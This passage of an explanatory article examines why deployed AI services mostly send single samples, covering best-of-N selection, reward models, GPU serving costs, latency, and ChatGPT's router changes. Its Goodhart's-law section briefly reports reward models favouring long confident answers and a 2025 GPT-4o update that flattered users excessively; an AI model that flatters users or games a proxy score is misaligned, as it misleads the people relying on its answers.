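# Why most AI answers are single samples, and whether spending will move to sampling and verification

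## What counts as sampling and verification in a deployed system

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software around it draws one according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Because every draw involves chance, running the same prompt twice will usually produce two different answers. The provider, the company that runs the model, can therefore generate one answer and send it, or generate several, compare them and send the one that looks best. Generating several takes more computation and often gives the user a better answer. Before anyone can say how much computation the industry spends on this, or whether that amount is about to grow, they have to decide what to count, because engineers use "sampling" and "verification" for several largely unrelated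 operations.

### One request, served two ways

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chat assistant for a reply to a customer whose parcel came late. The reply must stay under 100 words and avoid the word "unfortunately". In single-sample serving, the model writes one reply token by token, and the shopkeeper receives it. That reply is a sample, meaning one complete answer that a model generates for one request. The system has no other samples to choose from, so the shopkeeper receives this one even if the random choice of tokens makes it curt.

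Best-of-N serving starts from the same request. With N set at four, the model independently writes four candidate letters, which is called parallel sampling. A verifier then scores each candidate, and the system sends the one with the highest score and discards the rest. A verifier can be anything that scores or checks a candidate, from a program that confirms a mathematical proof to a rough estimate of what people like.

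Part of the shopkeeper's request needs only a few lines of code, which count the words and search for the forbidden one. Tact is harder. For that a provider can use a reward model, a second model that a developer has trained to predict how highly people, or some other grader, would rate an answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual recipe. People or automatic graders compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better. From many such pairs the reward model learns to give each answer a single number r, so that

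P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

The formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Suppose the four letters score 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 1.9. By the formula, a grader would prefer the third letter to the second about 85% of the time, but to the fourth only about 55% of the time. The system still sends the third letter to the shopkeeper, because best-of-N picks the highest score however small the lead.

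A provider can also use an existing language model as a judge to grade answers. *STEC* (2026), a paper on answering questions from several web searches, contrasts a judge, which needs no training for the task, with a purpose-built verifier, which must be trained on graded examples that someone has to collect. Malik and colleagues tried asking their judges to pick the best of four answers and to rate each answer separately, then reported whichever method worked better for each model.

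Their benchmark also shows roughly how far to trust such scores. Most of its items put one right answer beside three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The top-ranked reward model in their 2025 results averaged 84 points out of 100 across six areas. It scored 66% on items that test precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The researchers used short programs to check whether answers followed those instructions. A sensible provider would likewise use a program to check for "unfortunately" and the reward model to judge tone.

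Generating more candidates raises coverage, the probability that at least one of them is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the textbook formula for coverage as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of independent samples and p is the probability that each succeeds. A model that succeeds 30% of the time reaches 76% coverage with four samples. Zhao cautions that this result depends heavily on independence, because a model that misreads the request may misread it all four times. Coverage is also only an upper limit on how often the user gets a correct answer, because the verifier still has to identify a correct candidate, and a weak verifier may pick a confidently wrong one from the larger set.

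Some systems take a vote instead of using a scorer. In this method, called self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times and the system returns the most frequent final answer. It suits arithmetic, where two answers either match or do not, but it would be useless for the shopkeeper, whose four letters will all differ.

### Longer reasoning and tree search

Sampling and verification are forms of test-time compute, which Zhao defines as extra computation, after training, to answer a specific query. The term also covers sequential reasoning, in which a model writes a long stretch of intermediate text before its answer. This chain can easily use more tokens than the shopkeeper's four letters combined, but it still produces only one answer. Because each step builds on earlier ones, an early mistake can spread through the rest of the chain, as Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point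 out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. Parallel candidates start separately, so a mistake in one does not carry over to the others. A provider can also combine the methods by running several long chains and choosing among their answers, so a customer can't tell from a large bill for "reasoning tokens" alone how many candidates a system produced.

Tree search scores partial answers. The system generates a few possible next steps, has an evaluator rate each, continues from the promising ones and abandons the rest. The evaluator is often a process reward model, which rates single steps, whereas an outcome reward model rates the finished answer. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes the process reward model's output as a measure of how logically valid the current step is. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification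 Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) classifies tree search as a hybrid method because it explores alternatives and refines one of them at the same time. An abandoned branch is in effect an unfinished candidate, so its cost should be counted with that of the discarded letters.

### A score in training and a score at delivery

Reward models do much of their scoring during training, before a system is deployed. Their best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that its answers score higher. Rejection sampling, a simpler training method, is almost the same as best-of-N. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes generating many answers to each training prompt, often 10 to 30 or more, scoring them all with a reward model, and training the model further on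 the highest-scoring answers. Best-of-N also generates and scores many answers, but it gives the user the highest-scoring one and doesn't change the weights.

Meta's 2023 chat model is an early and well-documented case of sampling and scoring answers during training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes drawing K answers to each prompt from the largest model, selecting the one with the highest reward score, and collecting the selected answers into a new training set. Anyone who runs the finished model can still generate a single answer and deliver it without loading a reward model, because the scores were used to train the weights and aren't needed to produce an answer.

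So a developer may have excellent reward models, and may have generated billions of candidates, without spending anything on selection for its users. A workable test from Niu and colleagues is when the improvement becomes available. If extra computation improves the answer that the running system is producing, it belongs to deployment. If the benefit arrives only through a separate training process, they call it "training-time amortization". A deployed system can also produce several samples without using a verifier to choose between them. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT showed him two answers and asked which he preferred. That request produced two samples, but Lambert did the choosing himself. Such a click may later help to train a model, or it may only help the developer compare two versions.

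### Goodhart's law

The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, and Lambert gives its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Online restaurant ratings are an example. While few people look at them, they are a fair guide to the food. Then diners start choosing by rating, and one owner offers a free dessert for every five-star review. A visitor who compares three restaurants will probably never come across that owner's, but one who sorts four hundred by rating may well find it at the top of the list. The ratings may still roughly match the quality of the food across the city, but they mislead the visitor who relies on them to pick the best restaurant.

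A reward model's output is a rating of this sort, a proxy for the quality people want. Lambert's examples of the gap include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping more, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score through some quirk in the reward model's training. If a score is used only in training, the effects of its faults are already in the model at release, and a tester who draws single answers sees the same kind of answer that users will get. Best-of-N applies the score again on every request, and the winner among many candidates is more likely than an ordinary sample to be one that the reward model overrates. The provider can also raise N at any time without changing the model's weights, and tests on single answers would miss the change.

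Goodhart exposure is the extent to which delivered outputs have been selected by a proxy score that can diverge from real quality. A single-sample service has little of this exposure, though training can already have done considerable damage to its model. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively, and Lambert links that kind of behaviour to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive. He also notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N does. Selection at delivery adds to this existing problem and may not be the larger part of it.

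### What goes into the account

Deployed inference compute is the computation providers use to answer users' requests, excluding training and internal research. The selection and verification share is the fraction of this compute that goes to candidates the user never receives and to scoring or checking. This share has two versions.

The narrow measure counts discarded candidates and the scoring of all candidates, which is what the provider would have saved by serving a single sample. In the shopkeeper's case, that means three of the four letters and all four scorings, since a provider that sent its first letter would not need to score it. In a vote, the measure counts the surplus answers and the tally, though the tally takes almost no compute. In tree search, it counts the abandoned branches and the evaluator's work.

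The broad measure adds the checks that make an agent revise its work. An agent is a model that takes many steps with tools, such as a coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. Niu and colleagues describe a similar loop in a system called CRITIC, which uses a search engine or a code interpreter to check parts of a first answer and then corrects them. A step qualifies if it examines work already done and its result can lead the agent to revise that work. Running tests on an edited file qualifies, but opening a file to see its contents does not. The rewriting that follows a failed test counts as ordinary generation, because the user receives the repaired version. The tests run mostly on ordinary processors, so the measure mainly counts the model's work in calling the check and reading the result.

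Best-of-N and coding agents need separate measures because they do different things to the user's answer. Best-of-N generates several complete answers and uses a score to choose one. A coding agent usually works on a single version and uses error messages to work out what to fix. If one figure covered both, rapid growth in coding agents could be mistaken for rapid growth in best-of-N.

Both measures leave out speculative decoding, although engineers call one of its steps "verify". To speed up generation, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, keeping those it accepts. In its standard form, the method gives each possible answer the same probability as the large model alone would, so it does not select text for quality. Both measures do count Speculative Rejection, despite its similar name. It generates several candidates and stops the unpromising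 ones early, and those partial candidates count as discarded work.

The narrow measure also excludes safety classifiers, which are separate models, such as Llama Guard, that screen prompts and responses for harmful content. They check text and use some computation, but they pass or block a single answer rather than rank it against others. Counting them would make a service that draws one sample and filters it carefully look like one that chooses among several candidates. But if a provider resampled until an answer passed the filter, it would be selecting among samples, and the narrow measure would include the rejected drafts and the screening that rejected them.

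The most debatable exclusion is self-checking inside one chain of thought. Reasoning models often write something like "wait, that can't be right", go back over a calculation and change course. A chain that tries three approaches and drops two resembles sampling, but no separate verifier scores the attempts, and the dropped ones remain in the text that the final answer builds on. The checking sentences are also mixed in with the rest of the reasoning, so separating them would mean classifying the chain line by line. If such passages count as verification, both measures are too low by an unknown amount, especially for models that reason at length.

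## What extra samples cost the provider

Generating four letters sometimes costs the shopkeeper's provider about four times as much as generating one, because four letters contain about four times as many tokens. If the chips are otherwise mostly idle, four letters can cost only slightly more than one. The difference depends on how the hardware processes a prompt and generates an answer, and on how many other people are using it at the time.

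### Prefill, decode and batching

Providers run language models on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications in parallel. A model's weights are stored in memory beside the GPU's arithmetic units, and the GPU has to copy them to those units before it can multiply by them. Each step therefore requires both moving data and doing arithmetic. The GPU can do both at once, so a step takes about as long as the slower of the two.

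Serving a request begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. For each prompt token, every layer computes a key and a value, lists of numbers that let later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention. The GPU stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A prompt can have thousands of tokens, and the GPU copies each weight once and uses it for all of them, so it spends nearly all of prefill on arithmetic.

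In the next stage, decode, the model writes tokens one at a time, because each depends on the last, and adds each token's key and value to the cache. For every token, the GPU has to copy the weights again, along with the whole KV cache, but does only one token's worth of arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can copy data, therefore limits the speed of decode.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out what this means for costs. In his simplest case, with one GPU and short prompts,

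time per decode step = max(p·N / W, 2·N·b / C),

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one occupies, W the memory bandwidth, C the number of arithmetic operations per second, and b the batch size, meaning the number of sequences the GPU serves together. The first term is copying and the second is arithmetic. Only the second grows with b.

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, and an Nvidia H100 can copy 3.3 trillion bytes and do 10^15 operations per second. Copying the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so a lone user leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. With a hundred users, the GPU still copies the weights only once per step, so it produces a hundred tokens in the same 4.8 milliseconds. The copying and arithmetic times become equal at about 300 users, which Erdil calls the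 optimal batch size in this simple case. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone's tokens without making them cheaper. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour, a million tokens would ideally cost about $2.70 for the lone user and about one cent in a batch of 300. In the 2024 market data Erdil used, a leading provider charged 20 cents.

The GPU processes a second candidate answer for the shopkeeper in much the same way as an answer for another customer. If the batch is well below its optimal size, the extra candidate uses weights the GPU would have copied anyway.

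In *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026), Mobina Kashaniyan and Ali Jannesari of Iowa State University measured the energy Nvidia A100 GPUs used to generate eight candidate answers, either in one batch or in eight consecutive calls. The separate calls used 4.6 to 4.9 times as much energy as the batch. If each call used the same amount of energy, the batch used only about 1.7 times as much as a single answer.

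Batching saves less on attention. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains that sequences in a batch share the weights but each has its own KV cache, so the GPU must read more cache with every sequence added. With long prompts, this reading can far outweigh the GPU's other work. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 GB. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the GPU must read 36 GB of KV cache for every token it generates. Once the batch exceeds seven sequences, the caches take longer to read than the weights, and reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million output tokens whatever the batch size.

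### Speed has a price

A provider can generate each user's tokens faster by splitting the weights across more GPUs, so that each copies a smaller part, and by running batches smaller than the maximum. Erdil's full model finds the cheapest such arrangement for each speed, which gives a curve of cost per token against tokens per second for each user. If GPUs could exchange results instantly, he notes, a provider could quadruple the speed for each doubling of the cost. In practice, GPUs have to combine partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes a minimum time however little data it carries, so the cost rises steeply at high speeds.

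In benchmarks, the cost per token rises steeply as each user is served faster. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts the cost of serving the open model DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia B200 chips at about $0.56 per million output tokens when each user gets 50 tokens a second. At 125 tokens a second it is about $4, or seven times as much for two and a half times the speed. The paper compares this with Anthropic's "fast mode", which offered roughly 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, from August 2026, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cuts each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

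A fast, expensive service therefore has a lot of unused computing capacity, so extra candidates raise its costs by a smaller percentage than they would at a cheap bulk service with full batches. The very fastest services are an exception, because most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design. The weights are divided into many blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek R1 uses 8 of 256 in each layer. The GPUs need to read only those 8 for a single sequence, but eight candidates will mostly use different ones. Erdil's formula, which treats the choices as random, gives a total of about 57 experts per layer for the eight candidates. Most of the saving from shared weights therefore disappears when the machine is handling few other requests.

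### Eight candidates on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a more realistic case. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, modelled Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on an Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 GPUs. Each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, and B is the number of requests the rack serves at once.

Copying the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds per step, or about 869 milliseconds for the whole answer, whether B is one or one thousand (though at very small B the rack can skip some experts). Reading the KV caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per request. Prefill needs 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request and decode another 0.5. Epoch also assumes chunked prefill, a technique in which the rack works through pieces of new prompts while it decodes older requests, so that arithmetic and copying both stay busy.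 The time to complete a batch is then

max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

Suppose the provider generates eight candidates for every request. They share a prompt, so the rack needs to prefill it only once, but it must decode eight answers. Arithmetic becomes 1B + 8 × 0.5B = 5B, and copying becomes 869 + 8 × 0.5B = 869 + 4B. These best-of-eight figures, and the ones that follow from them, are derived from Epoch's formula, but Epoch published only the single-answer case.

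| Requests in the batch | One answer each | Eight candidates each | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 1,269 ms | 1.4 times |
| 400 | 1,069 ms | 2,469 ms | 2.3 times |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 4,345 ms | 3.3 times |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 10,000 ms | 3.3 times |

At 100 requests, generating eight answers to each instead of one takes 38% longer. The rack still spends most of its time copying weights, which it does once per step whether it is generating 100 sequences or 800. From 869 requests upwards, arithmetic is the limit, and generating eight answers takes 3.3 times as long as generating one (5 divided by 1.5). The ratio stays well below eight because reading the prompt accounts for two thirds of the arithmetic for a single answer, and the extra answers do not repeat that work.

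On a full rack, the multiple depends on how long the prompt is compared with the answer. With short texts, where attention adds little, reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. Eight candidates would then cost about 7.4 times as much as one for a 100-token question with a 1,000-token answer, and 4.5 times as much if the prompt and answer are equally long. But with short prompts, the rack can also handle more requests at once before it runs out of spare arithmetic capacity. In Epoch's figures, that threshold falls from 869 requests to 130 when the prompt grows to 25,000 tokens. A chat service with short prompts therefore needs more simultaneous users before eight candidates cost it nearly eight times as much as one.

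Caching raises the cost of generating several candidates relative to the cost of one. Patel and colleagues point out that a request can skip prefill for any part of its prompt whose KV entries are already cached, such as standing instructions or earlier turns of a conversation. That makes a single answer cheaper but leaves less prefill for several candidates to share. Coding agents are an extreme case. In the recorded sessions that SemiAnalysis uses as a benchmark, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and a cache could in theory supply 99.2% of it. With so little prefill left, eight candidates cost nearly eight times as much as one on a full machine, unless they can also share cache reads.

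### How far to trust the example

Epoch's text gives decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per request, but its equation uses 0.5. The discrepancy matters little, because with 0.3 the increase on a full rack is between 3.1 and 3.7 times.

The gap between the chips' rated and actual performance matters more. Epoch compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of a closely related Kimi model and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a further 5 milliseconds of overhead for every token. With these figures in the example, the penalty at 100 requests drops from 38% to about 14%, because the overhead is the same for one candidate or eight. On a very full rack the penalty rises to nearly six times, because at 30% of rated bandwidth the eight sets of cache reads take longer than the arithmetic. This is a rough estimate, since Epoch's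 30% also covers time spent moving data between chips.

Better software could remove much of that reading. All eight candidates use the same 8,000 tokens of cached prompt. According to *Read Once, Answer Many*, ordinary prefix caching stores such a prompt once, but the GPU still reads it separately for every request at every step. If software read it once for all eight, the penalty at 100 requests would fall to about 2% in Epoch's ideal model, and on a full rack it would return to 3.3 times even with the measured inefficiencies. Some of this saving occurs without special software. *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* (2026) reports that the total output of batches of 100 requests, each about 2,000 tokens long, rose steadily as the requests shared more of their opening text.

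The formula also ignores the memory that KV caches occupy. That's reasonable for this rack, which can hold tens of thousands of 8,000-token requests, but smaller machines run out much sooner. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) considers Nvidia's L4, a modest card, loaded with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The remaining memory holds at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens, or 139 if 90% of every prompt is the same text and the system stores that text once. Best-of-eight is practical on such a card only if the candidates share one copy of their prompt in memory.

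### Competition for idle arithmetic

Extra candidates cost the provider little when decoding leaves arithmetic units idle, but providers already have another use for those units. Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass through the large model. As Erdil describes it, a small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model processes them all in a single pass, as it would read a prompt, to compute the probability it would have given each one. The system accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a distribution proportional to the amount by which the large model's probabilities exceed the small model's. This correction preserves the large model's own probabilities.

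If the chance of acceptance is a and the draft has g tokens, each round yields an average of (1 − a^g) / (1 − a) tokens. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At a rate of 0.8, a four-token draft yields almost three tokens for one reading of the large model's weights.

Speculative decoding uses the same idle arithmetic as best-of-N. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil calculates that it raises the speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a slightly higher cost per token, and lowers the best batch size from 80 to 26. Epoch also finds that it lowers the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit, and Patel and colleagues find that it helps less in large batches, which leave less arithmetic idle. Extra candidates therefore cost a provider more if it has already filled its idle arithmetic with drafted tokens, chunked prefill and other customers' requests. Epoch thinks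 most major providers use speculative decoding, so the 38% figure is probably too low for a well-run service with a comparable load.

### Measuring the effect of load

The examples so far are calculations, but in *ATEST*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), who also compared batched and separate calls, measured how the cost of sampling changes when a GPU is busy. They ran two small open models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, on an Nvidia A100 and repeated part of the study on an L40S. The models answered 500 questions from each of four collections, two of mathematics problems and two of multiple-choice questions, and the system took a vote among several answers to each question. Meanwhile, a background program ran matrix multiplications on the same GPU at one of four levels, from none to enough to keep the GPU about 85% busy.

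With the number of samples fixed at four, a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, used 121.7 joules on the idle A100 and 455.6 joules on the busy one, or 3.7 times as much. The largest ratio was 4.1, on one of the multiple-choice sets. These ratios compare the energy for a complete four-sample query, not for one additional sample. The researchers counted all the electricity the GPU used while a query ran, including what the background program used, because they reason that a job on a shared GPU holds the whole device while it runs. The 4.1 ratio therefore overstates how much a provider's electricity bill would rise. The background work was also a separate program competing for the chip, whereas a real service would combine other users' requests with the candidates in one batch.

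The paper's main purpose was to build a controller that adjusts sampling to these costs. It starts with one answer and can raise the total to three, four, six and then eight. After each step it estimates how likely the leading answer is to stay ahead, and it uses the energy consumed so far to predict how much the next step will need. If three samples gave 42, 42 and 40, the controller would draw a fourth on an idle GPU but might return 42 at once on a busy one. On GSM8K it averaged 2.09 samples per question on the idle A100 and exactly one under heavy load. Accuracy was 60% in both conditions, but with only 125 questions in each, this is weak evidence that the extra samples didn't help. Without load and energy readings, the controller averaged 3.12 samples however busy the GPU was.

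The step-by-step controller's slowest answers took longer because it had to finish one group of samples before deciding on the next. It took 1.08 seconds to answer 95% of GSM8K questions, while a version that chose the number of samples in advance and generated them in one batch took 0.51 seconds. On one multiple-choice set, the controller also handled fewer questions per second, 16.6 against 29.7. Under steady load, drawing four samples every time used the least energy per correct answer on three of the four question sets, so adjusting to load is worthwhile mainly when load changes a lot.

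### Busy days and quiet nights

For a provider short of chips, the main drawback of extra samples is that it can serve fewer users. In Epoch's idealized model, a full rack completes about 667 requests a second with one answer each, but only 200 with eight candidates each. If one request in ten received eight candidates, the rack would serve 19% fewer requests overall. The provider would have to turn customers away, slow everyone down or buy more racks. Epoch believes demand for tokens is outgrowing supply, and cites Anthropic's reduced quotas at peak hours as a sign of the strain. Under those conditions, a better answer for one user has to be worth more than two lost requests from others, even before the provider pays to score the candidates.

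At night the same provider may have racks running at a tenth of their daytime load. It pays for the chips whether or not they are in use, so generating eight candidates mostly adds electricity use and a small delay for the few other users. The formula's 38%, or 14% with measured inefficiencies, applies here, but it represents only extra running time on machines with spare capacity.

Using idle chips for extra samples is not always free, though, because the provider may have other uses for them. Anthropic encourages customers to move work to off-peak hours, and SemiAnalysis notes that a provider can reassign GPUs from one kind of serving to another hour by hour. A provider can also run training or discounted bulk jobs at night. If it does, extra samples again displace other work. They are cheapest for work that can wait for a gap in demand, such as a report due in the morning, and most expensive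 for a chat message sent at the busiest time of day.

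## Why waiting time favours a single answer

Idle chips make extra samples cheap for the provider, but the user still has to wait for them. Chat services can hide most of the time a model spends writing a single answer, which they can't do when the system has to choose among several.

### Streaming

Prefill ends by producing the first token of the answer (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*). The provider can stream the answer, sending each token to the user's screen as soon as it is generated. The user then mainly notices the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. This delay consists of prefill and any time spent in a queue, and it is usually under a second for a short question on a service with spare capacity. After that, at 50 tokens a second, the text appears at more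 than 30 words a second, several times faster than people read.

A provider that generates four letters for the shopkeeper and picks one can't stream the chosen letter, because it doesn't know which one it will pick until the verifier has scored all four. It could show the first letter while the model finishes the others, then replace it if another scores higher. But by then the shopkeeper may have read half of the first letter or pasted it into an email.

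### Waiting for the slowest of eight

Suppose answers average 500 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. One answer takes ten seconds, but with streaming the user starts reading almost at once. If the model writes eight candidates of equal length in parallel, the user sees nothing until all eight are finished and scored, which takes slightly more than ten seconds.

Candidates differ in length, though, and the system has to wait for the longest. Suppose the lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which a candidate that is still unfinished always has the same expected time left, however long it has already run. With eight running, the first finishes after an eighth of the mean time on average. Seven remain, and the next finishes after another seventh, and so on. The average wait for all eight is

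10 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 27 seconds,

or 2.7 times the mean.

Assuming an exponential distribution keeps the arithmetic simple, but it probably exaggerates how much answers to one prompt vary in length, especially if the user has set a word limit. If lengths were spread evenly between 250 and 750 tokens, the slowest of eight would take about 14 seconds. Neither time estimate accounts for the larger batch, which can slow every candidate down.

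In the exponential case, 15 of the 27 seconds are spent waiting for the last two candidates. A provider could stop after six have finished and deliver the best of those in about 12 seconds. But it would always throw away the two longest answers, which is a poor rule for questions that need a long answer.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Measured waits can be much longer than in this example. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three open reasoning models on one Nvidia GH200 chip, generating 64 chains of reasoning for each question and choosing the answer by vote. On questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B took an average of 145 seconds per question with one chain and 1,430 seconds, nearly 24 minutes, with 64.

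Queueing accounted for much of the extra time. As the chains grow, their KV caches fill the chip's memory, and the serving software suspends some chains until others finish. In one run with an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the researchers recorded 1,526 seconds of waiting and 1,256 seconds of decoding.

Whenever memory runs out, their method, STEP, drops the chain with the lowest average score so far. The scores come from a small neural network that uses the model's internal state at the end of each reasoning step to estimate the chance that the chain will reach a correct answer. The researchers trained this network on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect chains per model. The final answer is chosen by a vote among the surviving chains, weighted by their scores. In the DeepSeek run, STEP removed the queue and cut decoding to 1,024 seconds.

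| Model, on AIME 2025 | One chain | Vote among 64 | STEP, starting with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 145 s, 81.3% correct | 1,430 s, 86.7% | 675 s, 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 204 s, 77.5% | 2,259 s, 83.3% | 891 s, 85.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 194 s, 78.3% | 1,687 s, 86.7% | 519 s, 87.5% |

AIME has only 30 questions, so the small accuracy gains over ordinary voting could be luck. The time savings are clearer. Liang and colleagues report average savings of 45% to 70%, but most of that comes from long chains of mathematical reasoning. On three other question sets, where Qwen3-4B writes shorter chains, STEP cut the model's time by only 8% to 12%, presumably because memory filled up less often.

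Even with STEP, users would wait 2.4 to 5.2 times as long as for a single chain, depending on the model and the questions. A provider with more chips could avoid some of the queueing, and the researchers accept that the savings may differ on other hardware. They tested only questions with a fixed answer and note that open-ended writing would need something other than a vote.

### Starting the next step early

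Tree search makes candidates wait for each other many times per answer because the system scores and compares them after every step. In beam search, the type Jeong and colleagues studied, a candidate that finishes its step early sits idle until the others catch up. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the steps and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored them, this idle time took up a median of 20% to 55% of the run, and more on harder problems.

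Speculative search lets a candidate that finishes a step early start its next step immediately, before the selection is made. If the candidate isn't selected, the extra work is wasted. Speculation saves time when the machine is handling few requests, but Jeong and colleagues found that with more than about eight at once, the wasted work made each token take longer than in ordinary beam search. Speculation also called the reward model two to three times as often, in small batches that used the chip inefficiently.

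Their system, SpecScale, is designed to keep the speed with less waste. It stops a candidate once enough others have beaten its score. Where candidates begin with identical text, as they did for 25% to 50% of tokens, it computes that text once. It also saves up scoring jobs from different requests and runs them together. On competition mathematics problems with eight candidates, SpecScale produced 1.51 times as many tokens per second as ordinary beam search with Qwen2.5-3B, and 1.43 times as many with the 7B model. With four candidates, the 7B model could handle about 1.6 requests a second, compared with 0.8 at the same delay under FastTTS, an earlier speculative system. Accuracy, which the researchers measured with the 3B model, stayed within 1.4 percentage points of ordinary beam search.

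These are good results, though they come from mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion weights, on a single Nvidia A100.

Choosing step by step could also bring back a form of streaming. The four-candidate version keeps only one candidate each round, so that candidate's latest step is certain to be in the final answer, and a provider could show it immediately. This would suit a worked solution better than a letter, because a letter's opening sentence is hard to judge before the rest is written.

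### The ChatGPT router

Providers publish little about how long their customers will wait. The best public evidence comes from ChatGPT, but it is about sequential reasoning, so it applies only indirectly to best-of-N.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, software that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. Before that, users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan (quoted in Willison, 2025).

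Many users had probably never opened the menu, so the low starting figures don't prove that they disliked waiting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that most people don't know ChatGPT has different models.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced daily active users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI's own release note, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, said the change was "to maximize choice", and the company told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

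As the Gizmodo headline suggests, OpenAI also had a financial reason, since the router had been sending free users to more expensive models. Some users had also complained about GPT-5's personality. The claim about daily users comes from one anonymous source who gave no figure, so nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of waiting from these other factors.

A smaller change in January 2026 affected people who had already chosen to wait. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company shortened the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that "users prefer faster responses". It shortened Standard again on 3 February after more testing. In January it had also mistakenly shortened Extended, the setting for users who want longer reasoning, and it restored that setting on 4 February. Less thinking saves OpenAI money here too, but this time the company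 directly cited users' behaviour.

Paying subscribers kept the router for longer. By June 2026, they could turn automatic switching on or off. In August, OpenAI gave free users a Think button and Plus and Pro users a slider for the amount of thinking (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). On 14 September, it retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro users as well, except where safety calls for it (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

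At the end of October, free and Go users therefore got a quick answer by default from Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and had to press Think for a slower one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists one remaining exception, a Business account setting that controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking time by itself. OpenAI changes its models often (MacRumors (2026) reported on 23 November that GPT-6.2 Sol had reached ChatGPT's Chat tab), but over several generations it has moved steadily towards letting users decide when to wait.

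A best-of-eight answer without long reasoning would take tens of seconds rather than minutes, and users might accept that. The wait would still be harder to hide than the wait for a long chain of thought. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and to add what it finds later. That works because later findings extend the same answer, whereas a winning second candidate would have to replace the first. OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button that cuts the thinking short. A best-of-N system could include a similar button that delivers the best candidate finished so far, though a user who pressed it early would often get a single sample.

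### Programmers and Claude Code

Programmers objected when Anthropic shortened their wait for answers from its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent has effort levels that control how much the model thinks, and Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some users then found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

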